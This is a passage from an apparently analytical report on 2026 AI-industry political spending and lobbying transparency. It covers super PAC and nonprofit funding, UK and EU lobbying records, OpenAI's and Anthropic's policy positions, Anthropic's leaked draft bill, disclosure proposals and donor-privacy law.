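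The network also has its own nonprofit arm, Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for national AI rules and generally does not have to disclose its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it at its launch as an offshoot of the super PAC. Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to FEC data cited in Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that Build American AI had about $50 million in cash by August 2026.

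Most of that $50 million can't have come from Leading the Future's main committee. By Koltai's figures, the committee had paid out about $52 million by early November, including $40 million to Think Big and American Mission. Even if the remaining $12 million all went to Build American AI, the nonprofit must have received at least $38 million from elsewhere. This calculation relies on the nonprofit's own statement of its cash. The other super PACs could have sent it some of the money, but their reports would show that.

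Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, seemed to identify one of the sources. In May 2026 he texted a reporter that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI replied that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI, and Leading the Future denied that the network had ever received money from OpenAI.

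Leamer may have been loosely describing Brockman's gift to the super PAC, part of which could have reached Leamer's group, Build American AI. That explanation would reconcile the statements. A public list of the group's donors would show whether the explanation is right, but the group doesn't have to publish one.

Transformer argued in April that Public First Action was worse than the other nonprofits because it was the only one passing money to super PACs. It may no longer be the only one, since Build American AI announced its own super PAC, Building the Future, in August. If Build American AI funds the super PAC, the FEC reports will list the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors.

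Leading the Future's super PACs are much less open about whom they pay. American Mission has spent $17.4 million through a Delaware company called Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big has spent $21.3 million through another, Lantern Production Consultants. These figures are from Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. The payments covered advertising production, media placement and consulting, but because they went through these two companies, an outsider can see the total and not which firms did the work.

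Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) argues that neither company looks like a genuine supplier and that the super PACs therefore broke the reporting rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both companies registered on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centres as their addresses. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. Committees can normally report a main contractor without listing its subcontractors, so the case depends on whether these companies are real contractors.

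The FEC can't currently decide the question. In September only two of its six seats were filled, too few to hold a formal meeting, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Can a President Control a Super PAC?*. Committees still have to file their reports, but a group accused of hiding information faces little risk of FEC enforcement.

Public First's network conceals most of the people who fund its super PACs, while Leading the Future's super PACs conceal most of the firms they pay. Voters have more reason to care about donors, because a donor may want something from the winner. But suppliers' names matter too, because they can reveal that an outside group and a candidate share a consultant, which is one way to detect illegal coordination.

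### The British records

Britain publishes more about ministers' meetings than about the lobbying of anyone else. Its register of consultant lobbyists covers firms and self-employed people that clients pay to contact ministers or permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants in each department. They must list those clients every quarter. Staff who lobby for their own employer don't have to register, and neither does anyone who lobbies only backbench MPs.

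Government departments publish their ministers' meetings with outside organisations, normally every three months, with a few words about the purpose. MPs must register donations above £1,500, and gifts or hospitality above £300, within 28 days. If ControlAI flew an MP to a conference abroad, the MP would have to register the trip. A free briefing doesn't count as a gift, so an hour spent explaining extinction risk in the MP's office would leave no official record.

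Scotland has stricter rules than Westminster. Organisations that pay people to lobby members of the Scottish Parliament face to face or by video call must register those conversations and say what they were about. Employers with fewer than ten full-time staff are usually exempt. ControlAI has briefed legislators in Scotland and reported having fewer than 15 people, so it is close to the exemption threshold. A similar rule at Westminster would let outsiders check much of its claim to have held more than 160 meetings.

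### The EU register

The EU Transparency Register covers in-house lobbyists as well as consultants. Registration is voluntary in theory, but commissioners and senior officials won't meet unregistered lobbyists. Commissioners publish their meetings, and members of the European Parliament must publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. Neither the US Congress nor Westminster has a comparable rule for its ordinary members.

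Companies on the register give the cost of their EU lobbying as a range, along with the number of staff involved and the laws they are tracking. Noncommercial groups give their total budget and main types of funding. They must also name any donor whose contribution exceeds both €10,000 and 10% of the budget. A group with a €5 million budget would have to name a donor who gave €600,000, but it could receive €250,000 from each of 20 donors without naming any of them.

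The entry covers the most recent financial year, so older gifts are hard to see. The Future of Life Institute received Vitalik Buterin's tokens in 2021. If it is still spending that money, its current entry doesn't have to name him, even if his gift pays for all of its work in Brussels.

Someone looking for one safety group and one AI company in each set of records would find roughly this:

| Record | AI safety group | AI company |
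|---|---|---|
| UK register of consultant lobbyists | ControlAI: nothing about its own staff | Google: nothing about its own staff, though any agency it hires to contact ministers must list it |
| UK ministers' meetings, late 2024 to late 2025 | ControlAI: about one meeting on AI | Google and Google DeepMind: 37 meetings with the technology department alone |
| UK register of MPs' interests | ControlAI: gifts, trips and donations above the thresholds, but not briefings | Google: the same |
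| EU Transparency Register | Future of Life Institute: budget, lobbying staff, and any donor above both thresholds | OpenAI: a cost range, lobbying staff, and the laws it follows |

The British records contain far more about Google's access to ministers than about ControlAI's work in Parliament. They don't identify ControlAI's funders, and British company accounts don't have to name donors.

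## When stated aims and actions differ

Public records show that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, but not what they hoped to get for it. Donors can disagree with a group they fund, and a group can describe its aims in words that nearly everyone would accept.

### Vague phrases and advertisements about other things

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Reuters that the group wants "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". A "national framework" often means preempting state laws, although the phrase sounds like a call for more regulation. The White House's March 2026 National Policy Framework asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). States would keep their zoning powers and could still enforce laws that apply to everyone. They could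 not regulate AI development, or penalise a developer when someone else used its model to break the law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The unions and consumer groups that want a federal floor are also asking for a national law. OpenAI has called its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would build on state laws such as the one in Illinois (Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*). The phrase doesn't specify whether a state could later go further. Opponents of preemption also use loaded terms, as when Alex Bores calls it an "anti-democracy provision", although voters elect Congress too. A reader can work out what most of these terms mean in practice by asking what would happen to California's SB 53 when the proposed law took effect.

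Leading the Future's advertisements reveal even less about its aims. The group planned to talk about the economy and immigration, even if that meant never mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. In Texas it spent nearly $750,000 on advertisements for Chris Gober, calling him a "MAGA warrior" who would lower families' everyday costs. In Manhattan it attacked Bores for working at Palantir, a data company with contracts with the immigration agency ICE. Bores says he left because of the ICE work. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of Leading the Future's donors.

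Fairshake used the same approach for cryptocurrency in 2024, and its candidates won 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000. Advertising about what voters already care about makes sense, and Leading the Future openly told reporters why it opposed Bores. But a voter who saw only a mailing about ICE had no way to know that the dispute was over AI, so a win for one of these candidates is not evidence that voters prefer light regulation. Public First's advertisement for Josh Gottheimer at least mentioned AI safeguards.

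### OpenAI and its president's donation

OpenAI has long preferred federal rules to state ones. When it opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, it argued that Congress should regulate AI so that companies wouldn't face a patchwork of state laws (Fortune, 2024). A year later, Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, which planned to oppose politicians it saw as holding back the industry (Fortune, 2025). He wrote on X that year that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation".

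Brockman told WIRED in February 2026 that his political donations were connected to OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies" (Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*). This makes it harder to separate Brockman the donor from OpenAI, because he gave his own money to advance what he saw as the company's purpose.

On 1 June, OpenAI responded to questions about the gift in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, that OpenAI neither directs Leading the Future nor can see into its operations, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also said that OpenAI itself had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, and asked people to judge its views by its public statements and actions.

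Two days later Sam Altman was on Capitol Hill promoting recommendations that included mandatory review of models. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). Later that month he backed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits. This was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, though it did not endorse the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

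Leading the Future kept spending, and Reuters reported in October that the group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of offering "lip service" to regulation because they could see where public opinion was. Seven OpenAI employees had given Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026).

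By then Brockman had stopped giving, though he never announced the decision publicly. He said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, and ten days after OpenAI's June statement he told staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes the message, in which Brockman also says he feels terrible that the group has become such a distraction. He didn't tell staff that he had changed his mind about policy.

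OpenAI wants federal rules and Leading the Future wants a national framework, which are compatible aims. The two differ much more on how strict the rules should be. OpenAI wants evaluations before release, while Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, who had wanted a stricter RAISE Act than the one that became law. OpenAI could reasonably say that it didn't choose to target Bores. But Brockman is not an ordinary employee, and in September he signed President Trump's safety accord on the company's behalf.

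In its June statement, OpenAI told advocacy groups to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing. It had also fallen short of this standard less than three months earlier, when its child-safety coalition often failed to make clear who was funding it.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In the framework published with his essay, Anthropic (2026) said Congress should override state laws only if it enacted rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

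On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The main terms compare like this:

| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government could stop a model | Significant risk of catastrophic harm, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
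| Who would order it | An agency or a court | The Commerce Secretary, subject to challenge in court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Outside evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; licensing worth exploring | The Commerce Department could license them | They register but need no licence, and developers may pay them |
| State laws | Override only in return for very strong federal rules | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | A similar override, which would also stop states from suspending a model |

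Parts of the draft should not have surprised readers of the framework, which recommended SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and listed court enforcement as one option. The draft is also stronger than the FRONTIER Act in places. Charlie Bullock, who called the draft "pretty reasonable", pointed out that its auditors would work continuously and have better access to information. He still judged it weaker overall, mainly because it gave the government much less power to write detailed rules or shut down a model. His comments appear in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a collection of reactions compiled by Zvi Mowshowitz, who favours strict rules.

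The draft's preemption clause is harder to defend. Anthropic had promised to accept preemption only in return for rules at least as strong as its framework, and the draft was weaker. The framework treated automated AI research as a fourth major risk, but the October list of grounds for blocking a model leaves it out. The framework had also suggested assigning evaluators at random to stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Scott Wiener and Bores questioned whether the draft met Anthropic's standard.

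Nathan Calvin of Encode AI went further, saying the bill would leave people less protected than under current law. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026), he objected that a judge would have to weigh how stopping a model would harm its developer, but not how letting it run would harm the public.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on 18 October. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints much of his reply. He said congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, that the draft left out some things Anthropic hopes to see in law, and that some members won't support any bill without preemption. He defended requiring a court's approval as a check on abuse, but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Anthropic had made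 some changes after the summer's incidents, such as letting a court halt a company's internal use of a model. Cimino conceded that the preemption clause was not precise enough, and promised to revise it and to reconsider the risk thresholds.

Anthropic had reasons to be wary of the executive branch. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Bullock thinks it might make sense to limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. That concern would explain why Anthropic wanted a judge involved, but not why the draft would stop California from suspending a dangerous model.

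### Asking for less than you want

Critics make a similar charge against safety groups, which often ask legislators for disclosure rules while some of their staff would prefer a pause or a ban. It is hard to know how common this is, because people who keep an opinion private leave no record of it. But people who share the groups' concerns have described the practice of asking for less than one wants.

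According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), Amodei's June essay defends the modest measures that Anthropic and others who expected rapid progress had asked for, such as transparency laws and chip export controls. He writes that they sought measures that kept options open because they couldn't convince policymakers who looked only at what AI could already do. Amodei thinks that phase is over, so it is odd that Anthropic was circulating such a cautious bill months later.

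Mowshowitz likewise assumes that people who circulate a bill ask for less than they want. He writes that the thresholds now in California law were "always a compromise", because people worried about AI wanted them lower and industry wanted them higher. Rules on how companies use models internally, he says, would once have been a "complete non-starter".

Supporting a modest law while wanting a stricter one isn't deceptive in itself. A legislator who votes for incident reporting gets what the bill provides, whatever its supporters want next. Trade associations that would prefer no rules also say they are open to a federal framework. But one law can make another easier to pass. Incident reports provide evidence for stricter limits, and a legislator who opposes a pause might want to know that before voting.

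Modest requests also have drawbacks for the people who make them. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's draft could become the starting point for everyone else's bargaining. Bores asked how anyone could see the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation and still think a plan from June was enough.

The practice becomes misleading when a group denies its larger aim or hides it from legislators who ask. Nate Soares's institute openly says it wants a halt, and ControlAI publicly moved from asking for regulation to asking for prohibition. Encode AI sponsored SB 53's disclosure rules and supported the employees' letter about pacing AI development, so a legislator could discover that the group's concerns go beyond disclosure. None of this shows what individual employees of these groups want.

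### The regulatory capture charge

WLRN reports that President Trump asked in September when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks and other critics answer that Anthropic expects the rules to hurt its competitors. If that were Anthropic's main motive, one would expect it to support licences and costly duties for small companies, and to oppose rules that apply only to the largest companies.

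Much of the record doesn't fit the accusation that Anthropic supports regulation to stifle competition. Its framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Few start-ups come close to these thresholds. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, opposed licensing in 2023. When the company endorsed SB 53, Amodei praised the bill for treating large and small companies differently, saying "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition" (KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).

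Other facts do suggest that regulation could favor Anthropic over its competitors. The state laws that passed mostly mirror what companies already do, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds. Anthropic already publishes safety plans and test results, so a law requiring them costs it less than it costs a rival starting from scratch. A power to restrict models after release would also be hardest on open models, as Alexander Muse argues. The likely losers would be Anthropic's large competitors, not the start-ups that critics usually mention.

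Capture can also mean that a regulator is too weak to restrain the companies it oversees. The leaked draft fits this version better, because developers could pay unlicensed evaluators and the government would need a judge to block a model. Anthropic's objection to letting California's attorney general sue under an early version of SB 1047 before any disaster had occurred also fits it better. These positions would protect OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, so they look more like attempts to limit government interference than attempts to shut out competitors.

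Sacks attacked the leaked draft for the opposite reason. He said its lower threshold for frontier models could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). A bill can be both too broad and too weak, so his complaint doesn't refute the safety advocates'. But if the draft kept the framework's revenue and spending tests, it would apply to few start-ups.

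The critics also say that Anthropic's investors have captured the safety groups they fund. If so, we would expect those groups to have been lenient about the leaked bill. Jaan Tallinn funds both Calvin's and Soares's organisations, but Calvin said parts of the bill made him "viscerally angry", and Soares said it would make it harder for a court to restrict an AI that threatens everyone. Bores and Wiener, the two candidates who had received the most from Anthropic's employees, also criticised it. This is only one episode, but it is a fairly good test because the bill was important to Anthropic and the people who criticised it had something to lose.

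In November 2025, Sacks made the broader accusation that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. Roytburg reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) that Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to measure the effect of donations. Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and that leaders across the political spectrum see its risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which aren't the fears these donors emphasise. If the money had created the distrust, the public would probably rank extinction much higher.

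The accusers have financial interests too. Sacks comes from venture capital, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI and AI start-ups. They gain if legislators dismiss warnings about AI as a sales tactic. Their interests don't refute their argument, and the same is true of Anthropic's valuation and its warnings.

### How to judge an actor's position

Evidence about an actor's aims is more useful when it is specific, costs the actor something, and wasn't produced mainly for the public. On that basis, the main kinds rank as follows, from weakest to strongest:

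1. Public statements cost little and are often vague enough to fit several policies.
2. Formal letters and endorsements refer to a particular bill. In 2026 OpenAI wrote to Massachusetts lawmakers objecting to AI rules that Anthropic and Encode AI supported, and suggested something closer to an Illinois bill (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). Those letters are more informative than a general statement in favour of safety.
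3. Texts written for lobbying show exactly what an actor would put into law. They may be opening bids, so they can exaggerate or understate what the actor would accept.
4. Money shows how much an actor cares. It is less precise about policy, because a donor pays for everything a group does and may restrict how it uses the gift.
5. Conduct when a real compromise is available shows what an actor will give up. A refusal is ambiguous the first time, since the actor may be waiting for better terms, but it becomes more informative if the terms improve and the actor still refuses.

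The table applies this to a light-touch group, an AI company and a safety group, Brad Carson's Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

| Evidence | Leading the Future | Anthropic | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Wants a "strong, responsible" national framework | Accepts preemption only with very strong federal rules | Called preemption a "generational mistake" |
| Positions on bills | Supports New York's final RAISE Act | Backed SB 53 and the Massachusetts rules | Said the FRONTIER Act improved on the June draft but needed critical changes |
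| Proposed terms | Its funder Andreessen Horowitz urged the White House to leave model development alone | Circulated a draft with preemption and limited blocking powers | Objected to an immediate override and to the lack of a whistleblower channel |
| Money | Spent about $8 million against Bores | Gave $40 million to a group that fights preemption | Ran advertisements against preemption before the June draft appeared |
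| Conduct over a compromise | Accepted the RAISE Act after Governor Hochul weakened it | Promised changes to its draft after the leak | Opposed the June draft, then asked for changes to the July bill |

Leading the Future's co-leader, Josh Vlasto, denies that the group opposes state laws and points to its support for the RAISE Act. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) explains that the group fought Bores largely because he had wanted a tougher version of the act. The group would apparently accept disclosure rules about as strict as California's, but will spend heavily against legislators who want stricter ones. It also backed Andy Barr, a Senate candidate in Kentucky who supports blocking state AI laws. "National framework" therefore describes the group's aim accurately but leaves out the most disputed parts.

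Anthropic funded Public First Action, which fights preemption, but Anthropic's own draft bill included preemption. The two are easier to reconcile because Carson, who leads Public First Action, told CNBC that he would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law. Anthropic probably does want binding rules, and stricter ones than most of its industry would choose, but its draft bill made it difficult for the government to stop a model. Newsquawk, citing unnamed sources who spoke to Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate bill on hold. Without knowing whether Anthropic wanted that bill to be stronger or weaker, one can't count this for or against the company.

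The evidence on ARI is the most consistent, but it doesn't settle whether ARI would accept preemption. Carson says he could accept it in exchange for the right concessions, but so far ARI has not endorsed any bill that includes it. ARI's response softened between June and July as the terms improved, which suggests it was bargaining. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed federal floor would remove ARI's main objection. If the final text also protected whistleblowers and ARI still opposed it, Carson's stated willingness to compromise would be much harder to believe.

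## Proposals for more transparency and the case for donor privacy

The public learned about Anthropic's draft bill from a leak, and about OpenAI's role in its child-safety coalition largely from journalists. Reformers want rules that would routinely make such facts public. Defenders of donor privacy answer that some of those rules would expose people to retaliation for supporting unpopular causes.

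### Naming the original donors

The DISCLOSE Act of 2026 is the main federal proposal. It would require super PACs, 501(c)(4)s, companies and other organisations that spend more than $10,000 on elections to name anyone who gave them more than $10,000, according to End Citizens United, which supports the bill. These organisations would also have to report large campaign expenditures within 24 hours, according to the official summary on GovInfo. The bill would also stop groups from passing money to one another to hide the original donor, according to *Pappas, Whitehouse Reintroduce Updated DISCLOSE Act to End Corrupting Influence* (2026), published by Representative Pappas's office.

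Public First Action, the nonprofit on the safety side, had moved $24.3 million into its three super PACs by the end of September without naming the donors. The DISCLOSE Act is aimed at this kind of transfer and would probably have revealed the largest donors.

Donors would have trouble getting around the $10,000 threshold, because someone with $1 million to give would need to split it among 100 groups. The *DISCLOSE Act of 2026 One Pager* (2026) from Senator Whitehouse's office describes an option that leaves a bigger gap. A group may set up a separate fund for election spending and name only the donors to that fund. This protects people who gave for other purposes, but it also lets a group choose who gets named. Suppose a nonprofit needs $10 million for advertisements and $10 million for staff. A donor who doesn't mind publicity can pay for the advertisements while an anonymous one pays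 for the staff, and voters will see only half of the money behind the campaign.

All 47 senators who caucus with the Democrats and 138 House Democrats sponsored the bill, according to Senator Merkley's office (2026). Even if the next Congress had 56 Democratic senators, the bill would normally need four Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature to become law.

Arizona already has such a law for its own elections, Proposition 211. KJZZ's *AZ Supreme Court upholds voter-approved dark money law* (2026) reports that 72% of voters approved it in 2022. A group that spends more than $50,000 on statewide races must name anyone who gave it at least $5,000, and the spending threshold is lower in other races. If a donor is an organisation, the group must find out where that organisation got the money. Arizona Chief Justice Timmer describes the aim as disclosing original sources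 "even when those contributions move through intermediaries".

The law requires a group to tell donors before it uses their money for campaign advertising, and donors can refuse. Those who refuse stay anonymous, but the group can spend their money on other work and put more of its remaining funds into the campaign, as Public First Action might have done with Anthropic's restricted gifts. The law also can't cover congressional races, where federal disclosure rules apply, so it could not have revealed who funded the AI networks' spending on the 2026 House primaries.

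### Publishing donors by choice

Public First Action could disclose its donors without waiting for Congress to require it. Transformer pointed out that the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue while hiding most of its donors. Transformer conceded that transparency about AI development and transparency about political donors have different purposes. Rules for AI developers help the public judge whether a product is dangerous, while campaign finance rules help prevent corruption. In both cases, though, outsiders need information to check what an organisation is doing.

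Public First Action could publish each large donor's name, the amount given and any restriction on its use. It could also publish its agreement with Anthropic, which would show what the company's $40 million may be spent on. However, nobody could check a voluntary list for omissions, and a group that publishes alone may lose donors to one that doesn't. Public First Action and Build American AI, the nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, could reduce the risk of losing donors by agreeing to publish on the same day.

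### Meetings, letters, fellows and creators

Lobbying reports could include what a company asked for as well as which bill it discussed. While California was considering SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom's office urging the state to treat companies as already compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reports that the letter became public when a former AI policy researcher shared it on X. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argued that the change could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements.

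OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said the company "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. A form with boxes for "support" and "oppose" would have revealed very little, because a company can request an amendment that removes a bill's main provisions without opposing the bill itself. Publishing the letter would have let legislators judge the request for themselves. Lobbyists could respond by making requests over the phone, so it would also help to log meetings and calls in a broader version of Scotland's register.

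A log that covered everyone who talks to a legislator could deter whistleblowers. Limiting it to paid advocates would avoid most of that harm, though an organisation could then send unpaid supporters to deliver its message.

The simplest reform for congressional fellows is to add their programme's main donors to the Senate's forms, put the forms online and extend the rule to the House. A Horizon fellow's form would then list Good Ventures as well as Horizon. A donor could avoid being listed by giving through another nonprofit, unless the rule traced money to its original source, as Arizona's does.

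Payments to online creators are harder for disclosure rules to cover. The new DISCLOSE Act would treat a payment to an influencer "to promote or oppose a candidate" as political spending that the payer must disclose, according to House Administration Committee Democrats' *Pappas, Whitehouse Reintroduce Updated DISCLOSE Act* (2026). But Build American AI's $5,000 offers were for videos about China taking American jobs. The agency wanted creators with left-of-centre audiences, and one sample script ended with "I'm Team USA!!!", according to itbb's *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter critical of the industry that relays WIRED's reporting. A video with no candidate in it would fall outside that provision. A rule covering any paid message about pending legislation would reach further, but the payer could still avoid it by asking for videos about China that don't mention a bill.

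The same newsletter describes a news site, The Wire by Acutus, that published 94 articles without naming an editor or owner. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, traced it to consulting firms connected to Leading the Future's network. None of the proposals above would clearly have required the site to name its owner, and lawmakers would find it hard to write one that did without also burdening genuine newspapers.

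### Public trackers

Trackers make public records much easier to use, though they don't reveal anything the law keeps secret. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes federal preemption of state AI laws, launched AI Money Watch on 10 June 2026. The site uses FEC filings to show which candidates Leading the Future supports and which it attacks, and how much it spends.

At its launch the site covered 21 races and 13 endorsed candidates, according to Common Dreams. Leading the Future's three largest beneficiaries were then all Democrats: Jesse Jackson Jr. with $1.4 million, Melissa Bean with $1.1 million and Ritchie Torres with more than $982,000. This was useful to Democratic primary voters because the group's advertisements often don't mention AI.

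But AI Money Watch follows only one side. It listed $5.7 million in spending against Alex Bores in Manhattan, while Public First's Democratic super PAC eventually spent more to support him. Someone relying on the site would have learned that people with money in AI wanted Bores to lose, but not that employees of another AI company were helping to fund the effort to elect him. Adding Public First would be easy, because its super PACs file the same forms.

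Demand Progress' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026) also wrongly calls the spending the site tracks "dark money." Leading the Future names its donors, while the undisclosed money is in nonprofits such as Build American AI and Public First Action. Demand Progress is itself a 501(c)(4), like both of those nonprofits.

Two other trackers cover both networks:

| Tracker | Who runs it | What it follows | What a reader could miss |
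|---|---|---|---|
| AI Money Watch | Demand Progress | Leading the Future's spending and endorsements | Everything the other side spends |
| Citation Needed | The writer Molly White | Both networks, with their affiliated nonprofits marked | Donors whose names are not yet due |
| Transformer | A publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving | Both networks, transfers between committees, and AI employees' donations | Donors whose listed employer isn't an AI company |

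Transformer's *About This Tracker* says it collects new FEC data every six hours, but the tracker can't show donations before committees report them. In July, Citation Needed showed $20.8 million spent by Public First's super PACs but only $9.2 million raised. The gap probably reflects donations that the committees did not yet have to report.

Trackers also repeat whatever a committee writes on its forms, so they can't show which firms did the work that Leading the Future's committees paid for through two Delaware companies.

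### The case for donor privacy

American law on donor privacy begins with *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama had tried to shut down the state operations of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, and ordered it to hand over its records. The NAACP supplied most of them but withheld the names of its ordinary members, and a state court fined it $100,000 for contempt. The US Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP. Members whose names had become public earlier had lost jobs and faced threats, so the Court reasoned that forced disclosure could stop people from associating just as a direct ban would.

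The Court extended that protection in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities that raised money in the state to give its attorney general the names of their largest donors. The state promised to keep the lists confidential, but nearly 2,000 of them had ended up on its website. Two conservative charities sued, with support from groups as different as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Zionist Organization of America. The Court voted six to three to strike down the requirement for all charities, not only the two that sued. California was collecting tens of thousands of lists to help investigate fraud and had hardly ever used them. After *Bonta*, a state that wants donors' names has to show that its demand is narrowly tailored to an important purpose, even if no donor has proved that they face a threat.

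Neither case was about election advertising. In *Citizens United* (2010), which freed companies to spend on elections, eight of the nine justices also upheld disclosure rules for election advertisements. Courts can still exempt a group if naming its donors would probably lead to threats or reprisals.

A lawsuit over the Arizona law is testing when donor privacy outweighs disclosure. Two conservative nonprofits and two anonymous donors sued under the state constitution, and the Arizona Supreme Court (2026) dismissed most of their claims on 29 June. It refused to strike down the law for everyone, but let the plaintiffs argue that applying it to them would violate their freedom of speech, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026). Both sides called this a victory. Campaign Legal Center stresses that donors who want an exemption must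 show they are likely to suffer serious harm, while Goldwater Institute's *Arizona Supreme Court Allows Donor Privacy Challenge to Proceed* (2026) stresses that donors keep their privacy rights when they give.

One of the plaintiffs, the Center for Arizona Policy, cites the 2025 assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and asks what might happen to private citizens whose names and addresses become public. Kirk was famous, so his murder is weak evidence of the risk to someone on a list of donors, but it helps explain why donors are afraid. The center also complains that the law exempts technology companies, the media and unions. A company that spends its own revenue has no hidden donor to name, so the complaint is weaker for such companies than it might be for unions.

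AI donors have their own reasons to want privacy. After the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, an executive whose firm sells to the government could reasonably worry about funding a group that opposes the president's AI policy. Employees may fear how their bosses would react, since anyone can look up which OpenAI staff gave to Guardrails Alliance, a rival of the super PAC funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

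These fears justify exemptions and fairly high disclosure thresholds, but not hiding every large donor. An ordinary NAACP member risked their livelihood by paying a small subscription. Someone who gives $1 million to election advertising exercises far more power over other people and is usually better protected from retaliation. The DISCLOSE Act would keep an exemption for donors who face threats or harassment, though its sponsors want to narrow that exemption.

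### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas rather than disclosure law to demand donor information from some of its critics. Elon Musk had sued to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company, and OpenAI used the lawsuit to subpoena at least seven nonprofits, including Encode AI, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

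Encode had three full-time employees. One evening in August, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to Calvin's home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. thezvi's *OpenAI #15* reprints its nine requests. In several, OpenAI asked about links to Musk or to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. In another, it asked for every funder Encode had ever had, with the amount and date of each gift. It also wanted all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53, which was still before the legislature. OpenAI reportedly asked another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for everything on SB 1047 and on a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

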